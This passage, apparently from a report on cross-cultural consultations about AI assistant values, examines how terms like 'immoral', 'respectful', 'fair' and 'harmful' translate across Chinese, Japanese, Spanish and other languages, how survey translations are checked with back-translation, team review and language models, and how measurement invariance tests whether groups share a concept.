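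These groups differed in more than language. The Americans were paid workers on an online platform with a median age of 30, while the Chinese participants had a median age of 22 and were probably mostly students. "Uncultured" is also a slightly odd word for spitting in the street, and "uncivilised" might have produced a different list. Neither problem is likely to explain why killing dropped from 82 percent to a single mention, especially since Buchtel and colleagues had found the same pattern with different participants and a fixed list.

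### Why bilinguals accept the translation

To translate "immoral" into Chinese, Buchtel and colleagues checked dictionaries and official documents, then surveyed 47 bilingual Chinese students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 students asked to translate the word themselves, 15 wrote *bu daode* and one wrote a variant of it. The other 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*.

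The students' answers show that *bu daode* is the best available translation of "immoral", though it may still be a poor match. The two words call different behaviours to mind but otherwise have a lot in common. Both express condemnation, and *daode* is the word for "moral" in "moral education", a compulsory school subject in mainland China. In its rules for that subject, the government asks schools to raise citizens with "public morality and civilized behavior and customs". A student who learned the word there could reasonably connect it with littering and still know that English speakers say "moral" where Chinese speakers say *daode*.

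Dranseika and colleagues also collected lists of examples for two other Chinese terms for the worst acts, *bu lunli* (roughly "unethical") and *bu hefa* ("illegal"). People associated *bu lunli* with wrongs against identifiable people, often relatives, such as adultery and neglecting one's parents. Its top ten shared only stealing and adultery with the American list of immoral behaviours. The *bu hefa* list was closer to the American one, with killing, stealing, cheating and rape among the top five in both. Yet "illegal" would be a bad translation of "immoral", since English speakers can call a legal act immoral. Matching lists of examples therefore cannot be the only test of a translation, and Dranseika and colleagues reject both terms as translations of "immoral".

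Translating a word into another language and back would not expose this problem either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral reasoning by language models, used software to translate an English dictionary of moral vocabulary into five languages and back, then scored how close the returning words were to the originals. The average score ranged from .81 for Hindi to .68 for Arabic, with Chinese at .74. A low score is a reason to check the translation, but a high score is little evidence that the words mean the same thing, because "immoral" can become *bu daode*, return as "immoral" and get a perfect score even if the two terms differ in meaning.

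One defence of the translation is that the words serve the same function even though people apply them to different things. Buchtel and colleagues mention earlier research that used the same Chinese word for "moral" and found that people's sense of moral conviction predicted their support for ostracising others, in mainland China much as in the United States. Perhaps calling something *bu daode* marks it as intolerable, just as "immoral" does in English. But if so, people in Beijing would more readily shun someone who spits in the street than a murderer, which Buchtel and colleagues find hard to believe.

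Another objection, which a reviewer put to Dranseika and colleagues, is that lists of examples show how people use words, not how they think. They reply that psychologists have long used such lists to study concepts, and that they found something similar without using the words. In *Moralization East and West*, they described various transgressions to Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants. The Chinese participants more often treated breaches of convention as moral matters, which suggests that the difference is not just one of vocabulary.

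The students in Hong Kong gave answers that language alone doesn't easily explain. They answered the same Chinese question as the students in Shanghai, but their examples were closer to Melbourne's (r = .58) than to Shanghai's (r = .15). Buchtel and colleagues put this down to Hong Kong's mixed Chinese and Western heritage. Even a good Chinese translation of a consultation item would therefore not ensure that everyone who reads Chinese understands it in the same way.

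Suppose the developer from the invented case asks whether an assistant should refuse "immoral" requests, and large majorities in Vancouver and Beijing say yes. Many in Vancouver will be thinking of theft and violence, while many in Beijing will be thinking of rudeness in public. Both groups would presumably want the assistant to refuse to help with a murder, so neither would object to a filter for violent crime. But that filter would leave out much of what the Beijing participants asked for.

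### Respect for rank and respect for equals

English speakers use "respect" for at least two attitudes. One is the regard that *Recognition in interaction* says is in principle owed to all persons equally "just because they are persons". The other is looking up to someone because of their age, rank or achievements. Two common Chinese words seem to match this distinction. According to earlier research that Liu (2025) reviews in *Understanding Respect through the Lens of Chinese and American Cultures*, people can show *zunzhong* to anyone, as well as to laws and opinions. *Zunjing* is for people of higher status or exemplary character, such as a distinguished scholar for whom students stand up.

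Liu tested the distinction between *zunzhong* and *zunjing* with 416 Chinese college students. Each student rated how central 18 features, such as honesty, listening and obedience, were to only one of the two words in the context of close relationships. The average ratings for the two words did not differ significantly on any feature. Obedience, for example, averaged 5.33 out of 7 for *zunzhong* and 5.42 for *zunjing*.

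The two words may be closer than dictionaries suggest, but this test could easily have missed a difference. Rank probably matters less between close friends than between a student and a professor. Nobody compared the words side by side. The feature most likely to separate them, deference, appeared in Chinese as "remaining modest", which has a different meaning. Liu also invited the students to add missing features, and about half did. Most of their themes came up for both words, but social status and competence came up only for *zunjing*, in answers such as "high status" and "economic strength".

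Liu also surveyed 227 American students and concluded that they associate respect with authenticity and openness, whereas the Chinese words combine moral integrity with a sense of hierarchy. The translation makes parts of this comparison unreliable. Liu worried that Chinese students would give low ratings to features they merely disliked, so the translators made the unpleasant ones more positive. "Judgmental toward the other" became "viewing the other person without bias or prejudice", which is nearly the opposite. Chinese students rated this among the most central features of respect, so an American who gave "judgmental" a low rating would have been agreeing with them.

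Japanese has a larger set of words for respect and related emotions. In *Action tendencies of respect-related emotions*, Muto lists six, including (with Muto's glosses) *sonkei* ("respect proper"), *keiai* (respect with mild love), *ifu* (awe with fear) and *kanshin* (admiration). For *The concept structure of respect-related emotions in Japanese university students* (2014), Muto asked students to rate the similarity of all 153 pairs of 18 such words, then grouped the words statistically by those ratings. *Sonkei* fell among words for a lasting attitude towards a particular person whom one considers superior, and was closest to those that imply slight affection.

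Muto repeated the exercise with adults aged 20 to 79 in *現代日本人における尊敬関連感情の階層的意味構造* (2016; roughly, "The hierarchical semantic structure of respect-related emotions in present-day Japanese people"). The 515 participants as a whole grouped the words much as the students had, but those aged 60 to 79 grouped *sonkei* with respect as a moral duty. Muto thinks the meaning is gradually changing under the influence of modern culture, though a single survey cannot rule out that people come to see respect as a duty as they grow old. Either way, "the Japanese concept of respect" is too coarse a label for a consultation that includes both students and older adults.

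*Sonkei* is a feeling towards a person, while the developer's phrase *keii no aru* describes how someone behaves, so Muto's results do not show what the Japanese participants in the invented case meant. But they suggest a follow-up question about whether a respectful assistant treats the user as a superior or as an equal.

The developer's check for insults covers only part of what people mean by respect. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes four dimensions of respect, derived from research with Israeli Jews and Palestinians: avoiding disrespect, giving people the politeness and rights everyone deserves, recognising achievements or returning respect, and attending to a person's particular needs and views. The check covers part of the first. In *Respect in the Eyes of Non-Urban Elders*, one 70-year-old defined respect as people not interfering with each other,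 while others spoke of a soft voice, courtesy or mutual care. An assistant that courteously gives unwanted advice would seem respectful to some of these people but not to the 70-year-old.

### "Fair" and "harmful"

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that "fair" has no exact equivalent in many languages. German speakers have borrowed the English word, and Spanish speakers generally use *justo*, which also means "just". A Spanish-speaking participant who agrees that an AI system should be *justo* may therefore be thinking of a just society, while an English speaker who agrees that it should be "fair" may be thinking of the rules of a game.

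Speakers of a language that lacks an exact equivalent for a word may still have the idea, and express it with a phrase or with a broader word that context makes clear. Disagreement about what is fair is also weak evidence of a difference in meaning. Two English speakers can argue over whether it is fair for a bank to consider an applicant's neighbourhood, and their argument makes sense only because they mean roughly the same thing by "fair". To test Wierzbicka's claim, researchers would need cases that separate the possible meanings, such as a lottery that follows its rules exactly but leaves the poorest family with nothing. If English speakers called the result fair and Spanish speakers would not call it *justo*, but both groups described its good and bad points in the same way, the most likely explanation would be that the words differ in meaning.

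Buchtel and colleagues found that American and Chinese participants largely agreed on which of the 26 behaviours were more harmful than others (r = .80, with a margin of error from about .60 to .91). The Chinese harm ratings predicted which behaviours *Americans* would call immoral (r = .77) much better than they predicted which ones Chinese people would call *bu daode*. In a consultation, answers about what is "harmful" would therefore be more comparable between these two countries than answers about what is "immoral".

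The correlation doesn't show how far the agreement extends. It compares the order of the ratings, so it could be high even if one group considered everything on the list more harmful than the other did. The list also ran from killing to talking loudly in public, which almost anyone would put in the same order, while AI developers mostly have to decide about cases in between.

The participants also did not say what kind of harm they had in mind. Gossip can damage a reputation, for example, and disrespect towards parents can damage a family. None of the 26 behaviours was a spiritual offence, such as desecrating a grave. Someone who believes in *usog*, the Filipino explanation of illness from the first section, might think a visitor can harm a child in a way that a German participant would not recognise as harm. The two may still share the concept of harm and differ only in their beliefs about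 what causes it.

According to *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link*, people perceive harm even in acts that seem to have no victim, and this perception turns disgust into moral condemnation. If so, people with different moral views would see harm in different acts, and a consultation could not avoid moral disagreement by asking about harm instead of immorality. The American ratings fit this theory well, because harm and immorality went together almost perfectly. The Chinese ratings fit it only if *bu daode* is not the right word for moral condemnation.

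### Comparing a word's neighbours in 41 languages

Surveys like these can cover only a few words at a time. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, used text to compare 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages. Their method relies on the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Software gives each word in one language's Wikipedia articles a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A multilingual dictionary supplies the translations.

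To compare English "Tuesday" with Danish *tirsdag*, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They find the 100 words in the English dictionary list whose embeddings are closest to that of "Tuesday", such as "Thursday", "morning" and "March", and record how close each one is.
2. They translate these neighbours into Danish and record how close each translation is to *tirsdag*.
3. They calculate the correlation between the two sets of figures.
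4. They repeat the procedure from Danish to English and take the average.

The alignment of a concept $c$ between languages $i$ and $j$ is therefore

$$a_c=\frac{r_{i\to j}+r_{j\to i}}{2}$$

where each $r$ is the correlation in one direction. "Tuesday" aligns very well, because the other days of the week are its closest neighbours in both languages. "Beautiful" and French *beau* align badly. The closest English neighbours include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", while the closest French ones include the words for brother, father and son. This probably has little to do with French ideas of beauty. *Beau-frère* and *beau-père* are the French for brother-in-law and father-in-law, so *beau* keeps turning up near words for relatives. Thompson and colleagues note that words with several meanings generally align less well.

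Numbers, units of time and family relations aligned best, with averages for typical words between .49 and .84. "Food" reached .42, "sad" .32 and "branch" only .12. Two collections of English texts averaged just .53 against each other, so .40 between languages indicates better alignment than it seems to. Concrete words did no better than abstract ones. The best-aligned groups all have a tight internal structure. For example, once a language has a seven-day week, the relations between the names of the days are more or less fixed.

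In a comparison of how closely word meanings align across languages, the category "emotions and values" ranked seventh from the bottom of 21, just below "social and political relations". Languages generally aligned better when their speakers' societies had more customs in common, even after the researchers allowed for geography and shared history. For emotion words, though, they found no clear link with cultural similarity, so the category's low alignment does not by itself show that culture is the cause.

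The method is also too rough for judging single words. Thompson and colleagues compared their alignment scores with people's ratings of how similar a word and its translation were in meaning. The correlation was .33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and .29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs, so the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in human judgements. Averages over whole categories correlated more strongly (.60 for Dutch and English). A developer could use the scores to decide which kinds of words to check first, but not to approve *respetuoso* as a translation of "respectful".

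Later studies cover more languages but do not remove this difficulty. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found that meanings vary less across languages within a subject area than between areas. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, using two multilingual language models to represent the words. They found that relations between "sociocultural" words were more alike across languages than relations between words for nature and motion.

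This result offers only limited reassurance about value terms, because the sociocultural group comes from a list of basic vocabulary and includes numerals, colours and words for time as well as evaluations. The similarities were also slight. Wang and colleagues measured dissimilarity as one minus a rank correlation and got .874 for sociocultural words with one model and .922 with the other, so the correlations were only about .13 and .08. The study had no human participants, and the researchers say the results still need to be compared with speakers' own judgements.

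Differences between embeddings can also come from the texts rather than the speakers. If Spanish Wikipedia has more articles about football than Japanese Wikipedia, the Spanish word for "respect" may appear more often near "referee". *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), which applies embeddings to words for feelings, warns of this problem and adds that the software may match the languages imperfectly, especially for culturally specific terms. Embeddings average over everyone who wrote the texts, so they would not show the difference that Muto found between older and younger Japanese adults. They also reflect how people write about respect, which may differ from how those people would judge an assistant's reply.

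Researchers can study what speakers associate with a word more directly by measuring reaction times. People usually recognise a word such as "nurse" faster if they have just seen a related one such as "doctor", an effect called semantic priming. Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, found the effect across a large set of languages, and evidence that its strength varies between them. In principle, researchers could use the same technique to test whether seeing "respect" speeds up recognition of "obey" more in one language than in another. But this would only show an association, and a person can associate respect with obedience while believing that the two are different.

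### Same concept, overlapping concepts, no counterpart

There are three possible answers to whether a value term has a counterpart in another language, and each has different consequences for a consultation.

The two words may express the same concept. People then apply them to the same cases for the same reasons, and any remaining disagreement is about facts or priorities. Of the value terms discussed here, "harmful" comes closest to this for Americans and mainland Chinese, at least for everyday behaviour. If 90 percent in one country and 60 percent in the other want an assistant to avoid harmful advice, the developer can rule out the problems with samples and answer scales described earlier, then start looking for a difference in what people want.

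Perhaps more often, the concepts overlap. For example, 83 percent of the Western students called cheating on one's spouse "immoral" and 79 percent of the Beijing students called it *bu daode*, and both groups readily applied their word to betraying a friend. They differed over killing and spitting. This partial overlap is a milder form of the construct bias described in the first section, and the developer can report agreement on the shared part. "Respect" presents a slightly different problem, because Chinese has two words for what English speakers call "respect". Whichever word the translators choose may emphasize one kind of respect, and an English reader of the results will not know which.

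Finally, a language may have no word for the concept. According to Dranseika and colleagues, Wierzbicka has found that some languages have words for "right", "wrong" and "ought" but none for "morality", and so no single word that distinguishes moral goodness from other kinds. The philosopher Edouard Machery takes this as evidence that the moral domain is not a basic feature of the human mind, since otherwise every language would have a word for it. That inference is open to doubt, because people can draw a distinction without having a word for it. But a survey has to use words, so in such a language the organisers could not ask whether an assistant should be "moral" and would have to describe what the assistant should do.

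## How is a value term translated, and how is the translation checked?

The best-known check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation. One translator translates the English text into another language, a second independently translates the result back into English, and the researchers compare the two English texts. The method suits researchers who cannot read the other language, because they can judge the English texts themselves. Van de Vijver and Hambleton (1996), in *Translating Tests*, acknowledge this advantage but describe how a poor translation can pass this check.

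In their example, a test for a Swedish-English comparison of school achievement included a question about where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live: the mountains, the woods, the sea or the desert. The Swedish version had "swimming feet", which nearly gives away the answer. A back-translator who knows what English speakers call such feet would probably write "webbed feet", and the two English texts would match.

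A translation can also be correct word for word and still mislead. The Dutch phrase for "butterflies in the stomach" suggests love rather than anxiety, but back-translation would return the same English words. Van de Vijver and Hambleton add that translators who expect a back-translation may favour literal wording, even if it sounds stilted.

Comparing a back-translation with the original sometimes makes a good translation look wrong. In the European Social Survey's Swiss questionnaire (2026), one English item reads "It is important to this person never to be humiliated", while the French version says "never to lose face". A back-translation would show a mismatch, but the researchers use this item to measure a value they call "face", so the French wording may suit their purpose better than a literal one.

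The same questionnaire contains a real discrepancy that back-translation would reveal. Participants rate how much each described person is like them on a six-point scale. The third option is "Somewhat like me" in English but *Un peu comme moi* in French, which means "a little like me", the English wording of the fourth option. Someone who feels a little like the person described might therefore tick the fourth option in English and the third in French, and would seem to hold the value more strongly in French. Back-translation is worth doing to catch such cases, but a match is weak evidence that the translation is accurate, and someone who reads both languages has to decide whether a mismatch matters.

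### Translation by a team

Many large surveys now rely on a team instead, usually following a procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) describe its general form in a set of guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, and Dorer (2022) gives the European Social Survey's detailed instructions in *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines*.

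| Step | Who does it | What they do | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | At least two translators, working into their mother tongue | Write separate drafts | Misreadings, regional words and personal habits, which appear as differences between drafts |
| Review | The translators and a reviewer who knows questionnaire design | Discuss every new item and agree on a version | Shifts in meaning, and words that people write but do not say |
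| Adjudication | A senior person who knows the subject and the survey design | Settles what the others could not and approves the text | Fluent wording that no longer asks what the researchers meant to ask |
| Pretesting | People from the population concerned | Answer the questions and perhaps explain what they understood | Misunderstandings that the experts did not foresee |
| Documentation | The team, throughout | Records the options, decisions and reasons | Unexplained changes, and odd results that come from the wording |

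A review might have caught the mismatch in Carroll and colleagues' study between the Chinese label for "non-maleficence" and the explanation beneath it. Documenting a translation can also help readers spot questionable choices. They can tell that "judgmental" became nearly its opposite in Liu's Chinese questionnaire about respect only because Liu reported the change.

Dorer wants the review meeting to discuss every new item, including those on which the translators agree, because both may have chosen the same poor translation. This matters especially for value terms, because two competent translators may well both choose the first word in the dictionary. A team can save time by giving each item to only one translator, but then it has no second draft to compare. A consultation that has to economise should still pay for two drafts of the items that contain value terms.

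Dorer's rule of thumb is that a meeting covers four or five items an hour if the discussion is thorough, so a consultation with forty questions, like the pilot of Global Dialogues, would need eight to ten hours for each language. That is a small effort compared with recruiting a thousand participants. Countries that share a language should also compare their versions and let them differ only where necessary. A consultation that uses a single Spanish text for Bogotá and Madrid cannot make this comparison.

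Dorer considers the team method better than back-translation and no more expensive. The research she cites found that teams produce more options and critique them in a more balanced way. This is good evidence that a team will notice more problems, but it does not directly show that the answers become more comparable. According to the European Social Survey's *Translation Assessment*, an outside provider also checks the language and meaning of the translations, and national teams look for formal differences from the English questionnaire.

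### When the English has to change too

TRAPD usually begins with a finished English text, so if a word in it has no good counterpart in another language, the translators can only choose the least bad option. In decentring, the team drafts an item, translates it, and rewrites the English as well wherever it is hard to translate, until every version has the same meaning and reads naturally. Van de Vijver and Hambleton pass on some rules for writing translatable questions, such as avoiding metaphors and preferring specific terms to general ones. "Members of your family", for example, includes very different people in different cultures.

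The European Social Survey uses a limited form of this approach called advance translation. *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey (ESS)* (Dorer, 2011) describes its first use. A Swiss team working in French and a Polish team translated a draft of the English questionnaire to find problems, not for use with participants. Once the English is final, however, national teams have to translate it as it stands.

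The survey's new version of the Human Values Scale went through this process. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the scale to measure basic values that people in many cultures distinguish, such as security, tradition and concern for others. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) report in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* that the old scale had 21 items, most of them two sentences long, with separate versions for men and women. The new one has 20, nearly all a single sentence beginning "It is important to this person". One old item combined the beliefs that people should do what they are told and that they should follow rules even when no one is watching. The new wording is simply that it is important to the person "never to violate rules or regulations".

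Teams tried out the proposed items in German, Italian, Lithuanian, Polish and Serbian before the English wording was final. The survey's staff then wrote notes for translators on what the words were supposed to mean, and Schwartz approved the items and the notes. According to the note on "humble", the word means "modest", not "submissive", and humble people do not think they deserve more status or praise than others. The German version accordingly uses *bescheiden*, "modest".

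The translators' notes make up for some of what the shorter items leave out. The old item on humility had a second sentence about not drawing attention to oneself, which every participant could read. In the new version, the explanation is in a note that only the translators see. The note may make the German item clearer than the English one, because nothing corrects an English speaker who takes "humble" to mean "submissive".

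Translators also do not always follow a note closely. For the item on being "personally safe and secure", they were told that it concerns wanting to be safe, not whether people feel safe. The French and Italian versions nevertheless use wording that means it is important to this person to *feel* safe. This is still something the person wants, as the note requires, but people can feel safe without being safe. "Humiliated" has no note. The French version uses "lose face", the German uses *blossgestellt*, which suggests being shown up in front of others, and the Italian uses the literal equivalent, *umiliata*, which could include an insult in private. These differences may be harmless, and a statistical comparison of the answers could help show whether they are.

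In a pretest in Germany, interviewers went through the items with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian. Most understood the items as intended, but Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. The researchers added "now" to the English introduction. Comparing the English and Russian texts would not have revealed this problem, because an accurate translation would have had it too. Some participants also did not know which state an item about a strong state referred to, so the researchers added a note for translators explaining that it meant the country where the participant lives.

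Sometimes no wording of an item works for a group, and adaptation is needed, which means using a different item that serves the same purpose. Van de Vijver and Hambleton mention a questionnaire on coping with stress that asked whether people had watched more television than usual. Researchers working in the Sahel dropped the item because the area had no electricity. Replacing it with a local way of taking one's mind off a problem would have kept distraction in the questionnaire.

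Adapting an item makes sense when a shared version would miss what matters to a group, but the groups then answer different questions. Researchers can still compare total scores if the groups share enough other items. A consultation usually reports each statement separately, so it has no total scores to compare. If 80 percent of Japanese participants want suitable honorifics and 80 percent of Spanish-speaking participants want a friendly greeting, the organisers can report both wishes, but they can't say that 80 percent of each group endorsed the same statement.

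### What language models catch, and what they get wrong

Consultations that cannot afford a team for every language may turn to language models, which could warn translators about difficult words or do the translating. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, tested the first use. They gave 282 survey questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for up to five aspects of each question that would be hard to translate. They made the request in three versions, which specified no language, Spanish for Spain, or Mandarin for mainland China. They then sorted the 8,460 replies by type of problem.

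The models' most common warning was that a concept might mean different things to different people. This warning is relevant to value terms, but it appeared for about nine in ten questions, whichever audience the request named, so it does not help a team decide where to spend its time. Warnings about formality were more selective. They appeared for roughly 7 percent of questions when the request named no language, and naming Spanish or Chinese raised that figure by about 15 percentage points. For Chinese, GPT-4 produced formality warnings much less often than GPT-3.5, so the newer model was not better in every respect.

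Metheney and Yehle lacked the expertise to check whether the warnings were accurate, but they tested ten questions with known problems, each under six combinations of model and audience. One question told the interviewer to ask a tribal leader for "the age of your kids", and the models flagged the problem of formality in five of the six combinations. They always flagged a question about pregnancy as sensitive. They never flagged both faults in a question about "your congressman", which uses a gendered word for an office that many countries do not have. Most types of problem had only one question, so these results are only a rough indication of what the models miss.

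Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, had a model do the translating. GPT-4o mini put 26 deliberately difficult survey items into German, and the researchers compared the results with the work of two translators and a reviewer who followed TRAPD. The translations were similar overall, and most similar when the instructions included examples from earlier questionnaires. The model's errors were of several kinds:

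- *Strength.* It rendered "extremely important" with *extrem*, where the team had *äußerst*. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas consider *extrem* misleading because it often suggests something radical or excessive.
- *Gender.* It gave only the masculine form of occupations such as "skilled worker", where the team had included both forms.
- *Local categories.* It produced unidiomatic German for some types of job, apparently under the influence of English.
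- *Survey jargon.* It translated "code", meaning to record an answer, too literally.

Five German speakers who knew survey translation then chose between the two versions without knowing which was which. They generally preferred the team's version, but all five chose it for only five of the 26 items, and the model's version got more votes on another five. Their agreement was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Sorato and Zavala-Rojas take this partly as a sign that the model's translations were close to human quality. It could equally mean that the judges cared about different things, which is one reason to hold a review meeting.

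Neither study shows how well a model chooses between Japanese words for respect or between levels of politeness. German is also an easy case because it is closely related to English. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas cite an earlier finding that machine and human translations of a personality questionnaire in 33 languages were most alike in languages from the same family as English. All these studies used models that are now old, and current ones probably make fewer of the mistakes listed above.

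Better models will not remove the difficulty of translating value terms, because the source sentence doesn't contain the information needed to choose a meaning. "The assistant should be respectful" doesn't show whether the developer means good manners or regard for the user's decisions. A human translator might ask. If a model returns only a fluent sentence, readers can't see that the translation reflects one of several possible meanings. The organisers can reduce this risk by giving the model the same note they would give a translator, and by asking for several versions, with an explanation of how they differ, for a bilingual reviewer to compare.

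### When nobody approves the wording

In a live deliberation, the participants write the statements, so nobody can prepare a source text or write notes on it in advance. On a platform such as Remesh, the vote may be over before any bilingual person has seen both a statement and its translation.

Using software to translate participants' statements allows errors that would be unlikely in a prepared questionnaire. The software might translate *respetuoso* differently in two statements, so that Japanese participants appear to prefer one idea when they only prefer the word used for it. It can also erase a distinction by translating both *sonchō* (respecting someone's views or rights) and *sonkei* (looking up to someone) as "respect" in English. When it translates a Spanish speaker's remark into Japanese, it has to choose a plain or a polite verb ending, which could make the writer seem curt or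 courteous to the people voting.

One advantage of live deliberation is that the author of each statement is present. Before the platform circulates a statement containing a value term, it could ask the writer for an example of what the assistant should do, and send the example with the statement. An example such as "does not lecture me about my diet" leaves less room for error than "respectful", though it could also be badly translated, and asking for it would slow the discussion.

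Organisers can also review the translations afterwards, but they need to check only the statements that shape their conclusions. At Dorer's pace, thirty statements would take six to seven and a half hours per language. The platform would have to keep the original and the exact translation that each voter saw. If reviewers find that a translation changed a statement's meaning, they cannot correct the votes cast on it, but they can exclude those votes and say so.

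### "Respectful" in Japanese

In the invented consultation, the Japanese participants saw *keii no aru*. A TRAPD team would have considered other translations. The table gives ordinary dictionary senses, and native speakers might distinguish some of them differently.

| Candidate | Rough meaning | What a person who agrees is asking for |
|---|---|---|
| *keii no aru* | showing regard | Some sign of esteem for the user, without saying what |
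| *sonkei suru* | to look up to | An assistant that treats the user as a superior |
| *reigi tadashii* | well-mannered | Correct manners, including suitable verb endings |
| *teineina* | polite, careful | Polite wording, and perhaps thorough answers |
| *sonchō suru* | to value and take seriously | Regard for the user's opinions, rights or decisions |
| *shitsurei de nai* | not rude | No rudeness, including the rudeness of overly familiar speech |

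Before anyone can choose among the Japanese translations of "respectful", the developer has to write a note explaining what the word means. Suppose the developer writes that a respectful assistant takes the user's decisions seriously and does not talk down to people, and that the word does not mean "deferential". Two translators work separately, and one writes *keii no aru* while the other writes *reigi tadashii*. At the review meeting, the reviewer points out that *reigi tadashii* is about manners, which are not in the note, and that *keii no aru* could suggest the deference that the developer ruled out. Someone then proposes *sonchō suru*.

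The Japanese verb needs an object, so the team has to say what the assistant should respect. English speakers can leave this open, and the developer had not noticed that the statement did. The adjudicator takes the question back to the developer, who chooses the user's decisions. The English statement becomes "The assistant should respect the user's decisions", and the Spanish changes to match (*respetar las decisiones del usuario*). Revising the English because of a point of Japanese grammar is an example of decentring. Many participants may also care about politeness, so the team adds a separate statement about it, which needs its own note.

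For the pretest, the team asks a few people in each language what such an assistant would do if a user made a decision it thought unwise. Some might expect it to help without comment, others to give one warning and then help. If the Japanese participants mostly give the first answer and the English speakers the second, the team should check the translation again. If people disagree in the same way in every language, the statement itself is too vague, and the team should rewrite it in all of them.

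The documentation should contain the note, both drafts, the change to the English and what people said in the pretest. It should also give the reasons for rejecting each candidate, for instance that *sonkei suru* places the user above the assistant. It should list any differences the team could not remove, so that whoever writes the results can mention them, and specify the wording of the English summary. If 85 percent of the Japanese participants agree with the new statement, the developer should report that they want an assistant that respects the user's decisions, without shortening this to "respectful".

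## How can answers to a questionnaire show whether groups share a concept?

Careful translation makes it more likely that people in different countries read a question the same way, but it doesn't show that they did. Their answers can provide some evidence if the questionnaire asks about a concept in several ways. For example, if people who want an assistant to use polite language also tend to want it to take their decisions seriously, they probably see the two as related. If these wishes are correlated in one country but not in another, "respect" may mean different things in the two countries. Psychologists look for such differences with multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, which compares how answers to different items are related in each group.

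### The factor model

In the invented consultation, the developer could replace the single statement about respect with three, and ask people in two countries to rate their agreement from 1 to 7:

- *Politeness:* "The assistant should use polite language."
- *Decisions:* "The assistant should take the user's decisions seriously."
- *Condescension:* "The assistant should not talk down to the user."

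The developer hopes that all three reflect one construct, namely how much a person wants the assistant to be respectful. The analysis is "confirmatory" because researchers decide in advance which items should reflect which construct, then check whether the answers fit. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review of these methods, write the model for person $i$ in group $g$ as

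$$y_{ig}=\nu_g+\Lambda_g\eta_{ig}+\varepsilon_{ig}$$

- $y$ is the person's answers, one number for each item.
- $\eta$ (eta) is the person's standing on the construct.
- $\nu$ (nu) is the intercepts, the answers to expect from someone whose standing on the construct is zero.
- $\Lambda$ (capital lambda) is the loadings, the number of points by which each answer rises when the construct rises by one unit.
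- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is everything else that affects an answer, such as a misreading or a liking for polite language that has nothing to do with respect.

The errors average to zero across a group, so the group's average answers are $\mu_g=\nu_g+\Lambda_g\alpha_g$, where $\alpha_g$ (alpha) is the group's mean on the construct.

A construct has no natural unit. Researchers have to choose one, for instance by setting the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 in one country. They can then work out the loadings from the covariances, which measure how far the answers to two items rise and fall together. If the construct is the only thing that connects the items, the covariance of any two is the product of their loadings. With three items, the loading of the politeness item therefore follows from

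$$\lambda_{\text{pol}}^2=\frac{\text{cov}(\text{pol},\text{dec})\times\text{cov}(\text{pol},\text{con})}{\text{cov}(\text{dec},\text{con})}$$

If all three covariances are 1, the loading is 1. If politeness has a covariance of only 0.4 with each of the other items, its loading is 0.4, so it has less to do with what the other two share.

### How one item can create a false difference

Suppose people in countries A and B want respect from an assistant equally, with a mean of 0 on the construct in both, and every loading is 1. The only difference is that people in B agree more readily with the politeness item, perhaps because they expect polite language from any service, whatever they think about respect.

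| Item | Intercept in A | Intercept in B |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Decisions | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Condescension | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **Average answer** | **4.1** | **4.4** |

A developer who compares the averages will report that people in B want more respect, but the whole gap of 0.3 comes from a difference of 0.9 on the politeness item, averaged over three items.

A different loading causes a less predictable error. Give both countries the same intercepts again, but lower the loading of the politeness item in B to 0.4. The average answers now depend on how much people want respect:

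| Mean on the construct in both countries | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Country B seems to want more respect than country A when both want little of it, and less than A when both want a lot. The answers' relationships with other variables become misleading too. If being ten years older raises the wish for respect by half a unit in both countries, the average answer rises by 0.5 in A but by only 0.4 in B.

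Differences in loadings also give the developer better evidence about meaning than differences in agreement do. People in B may agree more readily with the politeness item for reasons unrelated to respect, even if their concept of respect is the same as in A. A low loading in B suggests that politeness is less closely connected with respect there, which is closer to a difference in the concept.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

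Researchers test whether the model is the same in all groups by adding one restriction at a time.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | No figures yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' means on the construct |

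(There is also a strict level, at which the error variances are equal too, but researchers seldom test for it because comparisons of means do not require it.)

In the example, the raised intercept breaks scalar invariance and the lowered loading breaks metric invariance. The level the developer needs depends on the claim. Claiming that people in B want more respect than people in A requires scalar invariance, while the configural and metric levels are more relevant to the claim that people in A and B have the same thing in mind. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) write in *Measurement Invariance* that once a scale has reached these two levels, researchers can meaningfully discuss the concept across countries but cannot yet compare means.

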